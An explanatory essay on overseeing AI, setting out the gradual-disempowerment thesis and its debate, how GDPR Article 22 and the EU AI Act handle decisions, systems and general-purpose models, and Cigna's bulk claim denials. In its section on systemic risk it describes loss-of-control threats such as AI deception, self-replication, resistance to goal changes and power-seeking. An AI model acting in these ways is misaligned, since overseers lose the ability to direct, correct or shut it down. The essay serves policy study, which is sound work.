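# Overseeing individual AI decisions and overseeing how much of society's work is handed to AI

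## What oversight rules check, and what gradual loss of control means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the ways people check, correct or stop what AI systems do. Most oversight applies to individual decisions or actions, such as a refused loan, a decision on a benefit claim, or a command that a software agent is about to run. Someone reviews the output, or has the right to, and can change it. A newer concern is that firms and ministries may each hand a little more of their work to AI every year, for reasons that seem sound at the time, until people can no longer steer the economy or the state. This could happen even if an agency carefully reviewed every AI output, because those reviews don't measure how much work has been handed to AI.

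### Single decisions and whole functions

Decision-level oversight is human review of single AI outputs or actions, usually to protect the person each one affects. For example, a caseworker might read an AI-drafted refusal before it goes out. System-level oversight covers a whole function or sector, including how much of its work AI performs. "System" here means something like a country's benefits administration, not a piece of software. Requiring a company to supervise one AI product falls short of system-level oversight if nobody has to find out what share of the work that product and others like it do.

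A societal function is a continuing job that society depends on, such as deciding benefit claims, lending or drafting law. Aggregate delegation is the share of a function's decisions and work that has passed from people to AI, across all systems and organisations. The definition includes work as well as decisions because an official can still sign every letter while AI does the reading, drafting and recommending.

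Oversight has to cover more than single outputs, because outputs that are each harmless can do harm together. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, contrast one toxic output, which a developer can fix in the model, with a million coherent and rule-abiding public comments on a proposed regulation. None of the comments is objectionable, but the agency that has to read them stops functioning. Something similar happened without AI after the 2020 US election, when activists flooded local offices with requests for public records and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. AI makes such a flood nearly free to produce. The agency's obvious defence is to let AI sort the incoming material, which hands part of the agency's reading to AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the sorting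 then determines whose voice gets through.

Their position paper describes how AI could weaken social and political institutions, for example by flooding agencies, concentrating control of infrastructure and narrowing public debate. These failures can occur even where AI adds to human work rather than replacing it. The point about units still applies, because a reviewer who inspects outputs one at a time cannot find a harm that appears only across many outputs.

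### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps. It comes from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML. Earlier accounts of AI catastrophe mostly described a powerful system seizing control, but gradual disempowerment requires no sudden takeover and no AI system that plans one.

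The argument starts from why institutions serve people as well as they do. One reason is explicit control, since citizens can vote and customers can take their money elsewhere. The other is that states and firms need people's participation to function, so they have to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably willing. A government loses revenue if it ruins its taxpayers, and it needs officials and soldiers to carry out any monstrous order it gives. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He said schooling and the vote increased military strength and economic output, so countries that granted them pulled ahead of countries that did not.

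Liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Duvenaud attributes its emergence to need, but other explanations are possible.

Competition then pushes in the other direction. Once AI can do a job more cheaply or better than a person, organisations that make the switch gain on those that don't. For example, one firm might tell its AI to make the firm as strong as possible by the end of the year, while a rival gives the same instruction but adds that its managers must remain in charge. If keeping the managers in charge slows the rival down or costs it money, the first firm pulls ahead, and after enough rounds of competition, firms like it are the ones that remain. The example depends on human control being a disadvantage, so the pressure is weak where control adds little delay or expense, or where customers and regulators reward it.

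Sahoo traces the same pressure inside government in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can.) Institutions begin to see human deliberation as a bottleneck because algorithms are faster, so they cut it. They then delegate more to AI, and people who no longer do the work lose the ability to do it. Without that ability, they cannot contest what the system produces, and the loss locks in. Sahoo sets this around 2049. It is a causal hypothesis, and each step could fail.

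There may be an intermediate stage before people compete with autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real use of AI assistants, argues that people will first compete with teams of people and AI working together. If the output of these teams drifts away from the values that people working alone would have expressed, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, then economically and culturally important work would drift too, even though people would still nominally be doing it. Researchers can observe how people use assistants, but the study presents the effect on the whole economy only as something that would follow under these conditions.

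Finally, Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts change how people spend and vote. Someone who no longer earns a wage, for example, depends more on the state for an income, just as the state depends less on that person's taxes. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, the arrangement may come to seem natural. They conclude that this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class as an existential catastrophe. Their case is theoretical, and nobody has observed the full loop.

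*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes gradual loss of control as a sequence in which people transfer consequential authority to AI, their meaningful agency erodes, and they then lose any realistic means of restoring it. Each transition needs its own evidence. Delegation alone proves little, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The issue is reversibility, meaning whether people could take a function back with the skills, staff and authority that remain. People can already count how much work has been transferred. Claims about lost agency and lost means of restoring it are much harder to support, and most of the dispute is about them.

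### The case against, and the replies

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, criticised the paper in a 2025 post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes and wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want, or end with power concentrated among a few people. In his view, neither is a new danger in which humanity as a whole loses out to a process.

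Human wages may disappear, but people own the capital, and if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax anything above that at more than 50%. Many people would be much worse off than the owners, but the owners would not be disempowered. AI may also supply nearly all culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume. Davidson accepts that citizens whose labour has no value lose leverage over the state, but doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose theirs, since truthful AI advisers would warn them in advance. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which alignment is solved and everybody still loses power are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or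 a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in a comment headed *Also very rough response*, and its strongest point is about whom an aligned AI is aligned to. Kulveit argues that a tax authority's AI will serve the tax authority, not particularly the minister in charge, and still less the taxpayer. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, which descends from bodies that collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The king once had considerable say over the levies and could spend the proceeds. The office still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no say. If government AI is loyal to the institution in this way, people end up merely approving its decisions. If it is loyal to one person, such as a president, the country has moved from a republic towards a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

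Davidson responded by asking why the officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that really serves the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people. The replies partly answer these questions. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that leaders knowingly accept bad long-term bargains, such as a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleases afterwards, and that each such deal puts pressure on rivals to match it. Davidson thought this reintroduced misalignment into the argument. The co-author disagreed, saying that the AI does what it was told and the person giving the orders is short-sighted.

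Another commenter in the same discussion objected to the royal example because kings did not lose power quietly or seamlessly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost the throne, Louis XVI was executed too, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining power knowing what had happened to these kings. On this account, the analogy favours the older picture of a violent takeover followed by surrenders. The commenter also allowed for a gentler cause, since aristocrats read the best writers, who were mostly commoners, and some were persuaded by them. The history is therefore poor evidence for a painless loss of power, but it still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title can survive for centuries after the power behind it has gone.

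The replies to Davidson seem stronger than his objection about property. Kulveit argued that income from capital makes people depend more on the state, because the state enforces ownership. Davidson asked how that could be, when ownership already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that a worker who loses all savings today can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses the pension may starve. Capital income without wages puts everyone in the pensioner's position. People who never had capital are even worse off, and Davidson hardly disagrees with the paper about them.

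Davidson and the co-author disagree more about reinforcement. The co-author complained that Davidson had examined the economy, culture and the state one at a time, which leaves out the claim that they make each other worse. Davidson made the good point that if the three begin in decent order and support one another, they could keep one another that way. The co-author said that the coupling could work in either direction. That is probably right, so the argument for a downward spiral has to show more than that the three are coupled. Davidson did concede that ordinary competition would push culture towards favouring the handover, even if people stayed rich.

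Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, some twenty frontier AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, while hundreds of smaller firms tailor the products. People adopt beliefs that justify what is profitable, including the belief that the far future is not their concern. Most come to prefer assistants that play down the danger. A minority resists and keeps investing carefully, but its share shrinks, partly because its members are reluctant to deploy AI.

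Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible on the historical evidence. People interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight, so a trend that looked smooth may branch or reverse. Jedlička uses historical parallels to show what might happen, without claiming that AI will repeat them. The criticism is a reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since Jedlička expects serious social conflict along the way. People also have to notice a change before they can oppose it, and those outside a benefits office may miss a change in who drafts its decisions more easily than they would miss a factory closure.

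Some critics doubt that handing much of society's work to AI would end badly. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), noted that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy did in the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. Davidson likewise thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could greatly improve on flawed human judgement, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Whether handing more work to AI is harmful therefore depends on how well the AI performs, whose interests it serves, and whether people could change their minds.

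Davidson's most practical objection is that a process that unfolds over years gives people time to study it and react, with AI to help them, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may leave no chance to respond once it is visible. This is a good argument, but it assumes that somebody is collecting the data needed to see the process and that somebody has the means to act on it.

### Registering and limiting

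Those two assumptions give two tests for any oversight arrangement, whether a statute, a government programme or a company's internal controls. An arrangement registers a shift if its records would show it happening, and limits a shift if something in the arrangement slows, stops or reverses it. An arrangement can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a statistics office might track the movement of work to AI perfectly but have no power over it, while an outright ban could hold the movement back without anyone measuring it.

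An invented example shows how a well-run review process can fail both. Suppose an agency decides 1,000,000 benefit claims a year. In year one, AI drafts 5% of the decisions and staff handle the rest unaided. By year five, AI drafts 95%. A human reviewer reads every AI draft before it takes effect, and reviewers overturn 2% of the drafts in both years.

| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---:|---:|
| All claims decided | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
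| AI drafts | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Drafts that reviewers overturn | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Overturn rate | 2% | 2% |
| Claims that staff decide without AI | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| AI's share of drafting | 5% | 95% |

The overturn rate is the number of overturned AI drafts divided by the number of all AI drafts. It was 2% in both year one (1,000 ÷ 50,000) and year five (19,000 ÷ 950,000). AI's share of drafting is the number of AI drafts divided by the number of all claims decided, and it rose from 5% to 95% over the same period. A review log contains everything needed to calculate the overturn rate, but it may not include the number of claims that staff decided without AI, because those claims had no AI draft to review. The share can't be calculated without that number.

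Someone might notice that the log had grown nineteenfold, but the growth would not reveal its cause. If the agency's caseload had risen from 1,000,000 to 19,000,000 claims and AI still drafted 5% of them, the log would also hold 950,000 drafts and 19,000 reversals, even though AI's share of the work had not grown. Sampling would hide even the increase in volume. A quality team that checks a fixed 10,000 drafts a year would find about 200 to overturn in year one and about 200 in year five, so its records would not grow.

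The remedy is to count every decision and record whether AI drafted it, which is routine and inexpensive work. When several bodies share a function, someone must also add up their counts and report each body's count alongside the total. Suppose this agency shares its function with two others that each decide 2,000,000 claims and use AI for 5% of them. In year five, AI drafts 1,150,000 of the 5,000,000 decisions, or 23%. That figure is correct for the function as a whole, but it doesn't show that one of the three agencies has almost stopped deciding claims by hand.

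Counting would let the agency notice the shift, but nothing in the example limits it. Each reversal corrects one claim, which helps the 19,000 people whose decisions are reversed in year five, but the next claim still goes to AI. A steady 2% reversal rate may even encourage expansion, because managers can cite it as proof that the drafts are as good as ever. The rate alone can't show whether that is true or whether reviewers now approve nearly everything out of habit, especially if they have nineteen times as many drafts to read and no more hours to read them in.

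Adding the claims that staff decided unaided to the drafts they overturned gives the number of outcomes that a person, rather than the AI draft, determined. This number is closer to what the disempowerment argument is about, and it falls from 951,000 in year one to 69,000 in year five. It is a crude measure, because a reviewer who agrees with a draft after real thought has also exercised judgement. Measuring who could still have changed an outcome takes more formal tools, such as the RAND model. The fall does bear on reversibility, though, because caseworkers learn the job by deciding claims, and the number of unaided claims that new caseworkers could learn from has dropped from 950,000 a year to 50,000. If those 50,000 are all of one unusual kind, the agency may have nobody left who can decide an ordinary claim.

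## European Union law: duties on decisions, systems and models

If the benefits agency in the example were in the European Union, two laws would govern its use of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts automated decisions about individuals. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets one group of duties for AI systems that do sensitive work and another for the large general-purpose models that many of those systems are built on. The agency could comply with both laws and still raise the share of its drafting done by AI from 5% to 95% without having to report that share to anyone.

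### Decisions: GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set its own suitable safeguards.

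An organisation might try to escape Article 22 by splitting the work, so that a machine produces a number and somebody else formally decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered that arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating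 the score could itself be a "decision".

The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse loans to consumers with low scores. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the details. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

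A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that banks almost always follow it. No single refusal could show this, so the judges did look beyond the individual case to a pattern across many loans. But that pattern is a rate of reliance, the share of low-scoring applicants whom banks refuse. The equivalent in the benefits example is the 98% of drafts that reviewers let stand. Like the overturn rate, that figure would give a court no information about AI's growing share of the work.

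The SCHUFA reasoning also may not apply to the agency. OQ's case involved three parties, and the gap in protection arose because the bank lacked the information SCHUFA held. An agency that holds both the draft and the file can explain its decision. Its reviewers may also have considered each draft, even if they approve 98% of them.

Article 22 does not require anyone to count how many decisions an organisation automates, so it provides no measure of how much work is being handed over to AI. The CJEU described the article's purpose as protecting individuals against the particular risks of automated processing. A person affected by an automated decision can obtain meaningful information about the logic involved and the expected consequences, but only for their own case.

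Article 22 works better as a limit on full automation. Where no exception applies, an organisation has to keep a person with real influence in every significant decision, so the cost of complying rises with the number of decisions. The exceptions weaken this limit. A national law could authorise the agency to decide all 1,000,000 claims automatically, as long as claimants could ask for a human to intervene. If 2% of them asked, people would examine 20,000 claims and nobody would read the other 980,000. Article 22 also does not apply to budgets, draft legislation or research, because these are not decisions about an identified person. Much of the work a society could hand over to AI is of this kind.

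The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged and restates that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. In a separate package in November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Its draft would also let an organisation use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. If legislators adopt that wording, lenders and insurers will find it easier to automate all decisions of a given type, and Article 22 will limit automation less in the sectors where it now limits it most.

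### Systems: AI Act Articles 14 and 26

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products. The others have uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, scoring their credit, and certain tasks in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Drafting legislation is not on the list. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The estimate counts systems and does not measure how much of society's work the other 85–95% perform.

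The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. In the benefits example the agency is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

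- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

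Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 1 includes democracy and the rule of law among fundamental rights, so a court might one day read the term broadly. Even then, Article 14 covers only risks from using a particular high-risk system. If the system handles each claim lawfully and accurately, its overseer has no reason under Article 14 to object that it now handles nearly all of them.

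Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to redirect an AI system, with the preparation and capacity to do so well. This differs from the "human in the loop" that people often say it requires, and is in some ways more sensible. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person without whom the process produces no decision from a person who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Lawyers widely read GDPR Article 22 as requiring the first role, whereas Article 14 requires the second. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, needs separate confirmation by at least two people before the deployer acts on a match, and EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

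A reviewer who reads every draft, as in the benefits example, therefore goes beyond what Article 14 requires. If the agency had an exception under GDPR Article 22, it could let the system issue decisions by default while trained staff monitored its performance and stepped in when something looked wrong. For many systems this protects people better than approving each decision individually, since someone who studies patterns of error can find faults that a hurried reviewer of single files would miss. It also removes the staff work that Article 22 requires for each additional decision, because one team can supervise the system whether it decides 50,000 claims or 950,000.

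A claimant's lawyer could object that the team's supervision stops being effective at some volume. Article 14 sets no ratio of overseers to outputs, but it requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Giving the same staff nineteen times as much work arguably changes the context. This is a good argument, but if it succeeded, the agency could still keep expanding by hiring more overseers or buying better monitoring tools.

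Reviewers often defer to machines, but Article 14 requires only that providers enable them to remain aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this because over-reliance also depends on how the deployer organises the work, which the provider does not control. They also quote an opinion in which the European Parliament went further and warned that, according to experiments, AI designed for a supporting role can acquire more autonomy than its makers intended, and that people then miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. This warning matches two steps of the gradual-disempowerment argument quite closely. The final Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, no longer contain it.

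According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk in the Act's sense, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources for oversight.

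Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. A series of these logs could show how AI drafting grew in the benefits agency over five years, but the agency could have deleted the first year's logs long before the end of that period. Like the review log, the logs would omit claims that staff decided without AI.

Articles 14 and 26 come closest to requiring reports on volume in their rules for police work. Investigators who search recorded footage for a suspect's face, which the Act calls post-remote biometric identification, must normally obtain authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They must document every use in the police file, and deployers must report their use each year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Several years of these reports could reveal a trend, although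 deployers may combine several deployments in one report and need not count investigations they ran without the technology. Legislators chose not to require similar annual reports for benefits, credit or asylum.

Articles 14 and 26 do limit AI use in one respect, because an overseer can stop a system and a deployer must suspend one that presents a risk. These measures apply only when there is a fault. The overseer also works for the organisation that decided to expand the system's use, and could hardly use the stop button to reverse a staffing policy.

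### What impact assessments and the public database record

The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment looks more promising because it covers how much a deployer intends to use a system. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must complete one before first using most kinds of Annex III system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the assessment's contents, which include the deployer's processes that will use the system, the groups of people likely to be affected, the risks of harm to them, the oversight measures, and how long and how often the deployer intends to use the system.

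Of these items, intended frequency is the closest to a count. The benefits agency might write in year one that it expects the system to draft 50,000 decisions a year. When that figure reaches 950,000, Article 27 obliges the agency to update the information if it considers the old entry out of date. A careful agency would then have a record of one system's growth. But it could also have answered "every working day", which would still be true in year five. The list does not include the number of claims that staff decide unaided, so even the careful agency would not report the share of decisions that the system drafts. If it replaced one drafting system with three smaller ones, the growth would be spread over three assessments.

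According to the European Commission's *Recital 96* page, the Article 27 assessment is meant to identify specific risks to the rights of individuals or groups and to plan what to do if those risks materialise. Frequency of use matters because a system that runs more often can harm more people. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need the authority's approval to proceed.

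The public database contains even less information. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, providers must enter their Annex III systems before they sell them or put them into service, and public authorities must enter their use of such systems. Private deployers have no such duty, so a bank's use of a credit-scoring system does not appear. The Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists every field, and none covers the number of decisions or AI's share of them. Providers give details such as the system's purpose, the data it uses, its status and the member states where it is available. Public authorities give their name and contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of their impact assessments.

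Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, most of this information must be public and machine-readable, so a researcher could track how many authorities have registered a system for the same purpose over time. This would show AI spreading from one authority to another, but not whether it was taking over more of the work inside them. In the benefits example, all three agencies that shared a function used AI in both year one and year five, so the database would hold three entries in both years. For policing, migration and border control, even the list of users is in a restricted section that the public cannot see, and that section leaves out the summaries of fundamental rights assessments.

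The definition of high risk creates a more serious omission. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. One tool might sort incoming documents, another might translate them, and a third might correct the wording of letters that caseworkers have written. Each could qualify for the exemption, even if the three together left caseworkers with little to do. Providers must still enter exempt systems in the database, but since the 2026 amendments they no longer have to summarise why the exemption applies or name the member states where the system is available. The European Parliament and Council justified the change as a reduction in paperwork and kept the provider's duty to document its reasoning,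 which authorities can request.

The Act does require one periodic review that goes beyond individual systems. According to the European Commission's published answers on the Act (2025), the Commission must check every year whether the Annex III list needs changes. When it considers adding a use, under Article 7 it must take into account how widely people use the AI system, how autonomously the system acts, and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. These are nearly the right questions to ask about a societal function, but Article 7 covers only whether a result can be undone for the person affected. It doesn't cover whether an agency could resume the work. The Commission would also need usage figures from another source, since the Act's own records don't supply them. Adding a use to the list would bring more systems under Articles 14 and 26, but deployers could still use those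 systems for as much of their work as they liked.

### Models: systemic risk and loss of control

Many of these systems run on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Act sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on these models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers of such models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents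 and keep the models secure.

"Society as a whole" is much broader than the health, safety and fundamental rights that Article 14 protects, and its wording could cover a society losing the ability to run its own institutions. How providers interpret it depends largely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber operations, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

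The Code defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. This describes a sudden takeover or a precursor of one, which is well worth guarding against, but gradual disempowerment can happen without any of these causes.

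Suppose five providers supply a country's banks with AI in equal parts, and the share of lending decisions made by AI rises from 10% to 90%. Each provider tests its model and correctly finds that it follows instructions, accepts retraining and shuts down on command. Nobody has lost control of anything in the Code's sense. Each model now makes 18% of the country's lending decisions, up from 2%, but its provider may not know this because it has no figures for the loans that bank staff decide themselves. Shutting down one model would not return the work to people, since its customers could move to the other four. Returning the work would require shutting down most of the five models at once and having bank staff who still knew how to assess a loan.

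The duty to report serious incidents does not cover a steady increase in lending by AI, because the Act ties the duty to events such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, it may consider how many users the model has. The Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This count measures the model's reach but not how much work each business gives it, so a business that sends one letter a week through the model counts the same as one that has handed it the whole claims department.

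The Code does leave room for a provider to list the handover of lending or public administration to AI as a systemic risk. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, and the characteristics they should consider include whether a risk compounds and whether it is difficult to reverse. The provider would have to argue that the risk is specific to highly capable models, which is plausible, since weaker models could not take over the work. It would then have to mitigate a risk that arises mainly from what its customers and competitors do, and it would be the only firm in the market turning business away, so few companies will volunteer. Legal scholars such as Nathalie Smuha have proposed rules aimed directly at societal harm, which would not depend on a single provider's initiative.

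The Act's strongest means of limiting a handover are at this level. According to a summary by Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, the EU-level powers are to evaluate general-purpose models, request information and corrective measures from providers, and impose sanctions. Restricting one widely used model could slow automation in thousands of organisations at once. But the Commission would first have to identify a systemic risk in that model, which would be hard if the handover were spread over many ordinary products. The Code itself would be a weak basis for such an intervention, because the European Parliament and Council describe the Act's codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

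Responsibility for supervision is also divided. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other deployers, and data protection authorities enforce Article 22. The AI Office can order companies within its remit to explain their systems and retain documents, so it could probably obtain usage figures if it needed them to enforce the Act. No authority is responsible for combining such figures with those of the benefits agencies or banks that use the products.

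### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

| Duty | What it examines | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision about one person | 25 May 2018 |
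| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | A model | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Database entries under AI Act Article 49 | A system, or a public body's use of it | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 27, for Annex III uses | A system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for Annex I products | A system | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The date for entering high-risk systems in the EU database is less certain. The amendments deferred only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49, which requires registration, is in the fifth, so the general date of August 2026 still applies to it. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the first section and do not apply until December 2027. It is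 hard to see how a provider could be required to register a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as one.

The Act also exempts a high-risk system that is on the market before its date in the table, until the system's design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one lawfully marketed unit is enough, and that the provider may then supply more units of the same type and model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A bank could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027, use it for 5% of applications, and expand it to 95% over the following years without coming under Articles 14 or 26. Software changes often, so many systems will probably lose this exemption through a redesign, but wider use alone doesn't end it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which would give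 a benefits agency two years and eight months after December 2027 to expand an old system before the oversight rules applied.

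## Health insurance claims in the United States: human sign-off at high volume

The EU's rules put no ceiling on how much of a function an organisation may hand to AI. A duty of human review might impose one anyway, because reading a file takes time. Suppose an organisation's reviewers have H hours a year between them and each review takes t hours. The number of decisions they can review in a year, N, then has an upper limit:

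N ≤ H/t

If a person must review each decision, making more decisions requires hiring more reviewers or shortening the reviews. This is the best argument that overseeing individual decisions can limit how much work is handed to AI as well as protect individuals. Health insurance in the United States is a good test of this argument because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds, and large insurers handle millions of claims.

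### What a review duty can cap

The ceiling depends heavily on t. The table shows how many full-time reviewers an insurer would need to review a million claims a year, if each works 1,650 hours a year.

| Time per claim | Hours for 1,000,000 claims | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 minutes | 166,667 | 101 |
| 1 minute | 16,667 | 10 |
| 10 seconds | 2,778 | 1.7 |
| 1.2 seconds | 333 | 0.2 |

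If each claim takes ten minutes to review, the work costs about a hundred salaries, and doubling the number of claims adds a hundred more. At ten seconds a claim, two people can review them all with time to spare. A law that requires review without defining it lets the organisation choose the time spent on each claim, and the organisation saves money by keeping that time short.

Even a strict ten-minute rule would not cap AI's share of the work. Suppose a caseworker at the invented benefits agency needs an hour to decide a claim unaided and ten minutes to review an AI draft. In year one, 950,000 unaided claims and 50,000 reviews take about 958,000 hours, or 581 staff. In year five, 50,000 unaided claims and 950,000 reviews take about 208,000 hours, or 126 staff. AI's share of the drafting rises from 5% to 95% even though every reviewer does the job properly.

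The rule reduces the savings from handing work to AI. Without any review, the agency could manage year five with about 30 staff, so the duty keeps 96 people reading files who might otherwise have gone. Keeping them makes the handover easier to reverse. Where AI saves only a little time per claim, review might use up all the time saved, but where AI saves most of the work, a review duty at best slows the handover.

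### Cigna's PxDx process

In 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 180 doctors working full time for the two months.

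The process began with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the procedure and flagged mismatches. Medical directors, the doctors Cigna employed to review claims, then signed the refusals in batches. Former employees said the directors did this without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50. An internal spreadsheet showed 121,000 denials by a single medical director in January and February 2022. A doctor working full time on those claims alone would have had about eight seconds for each.

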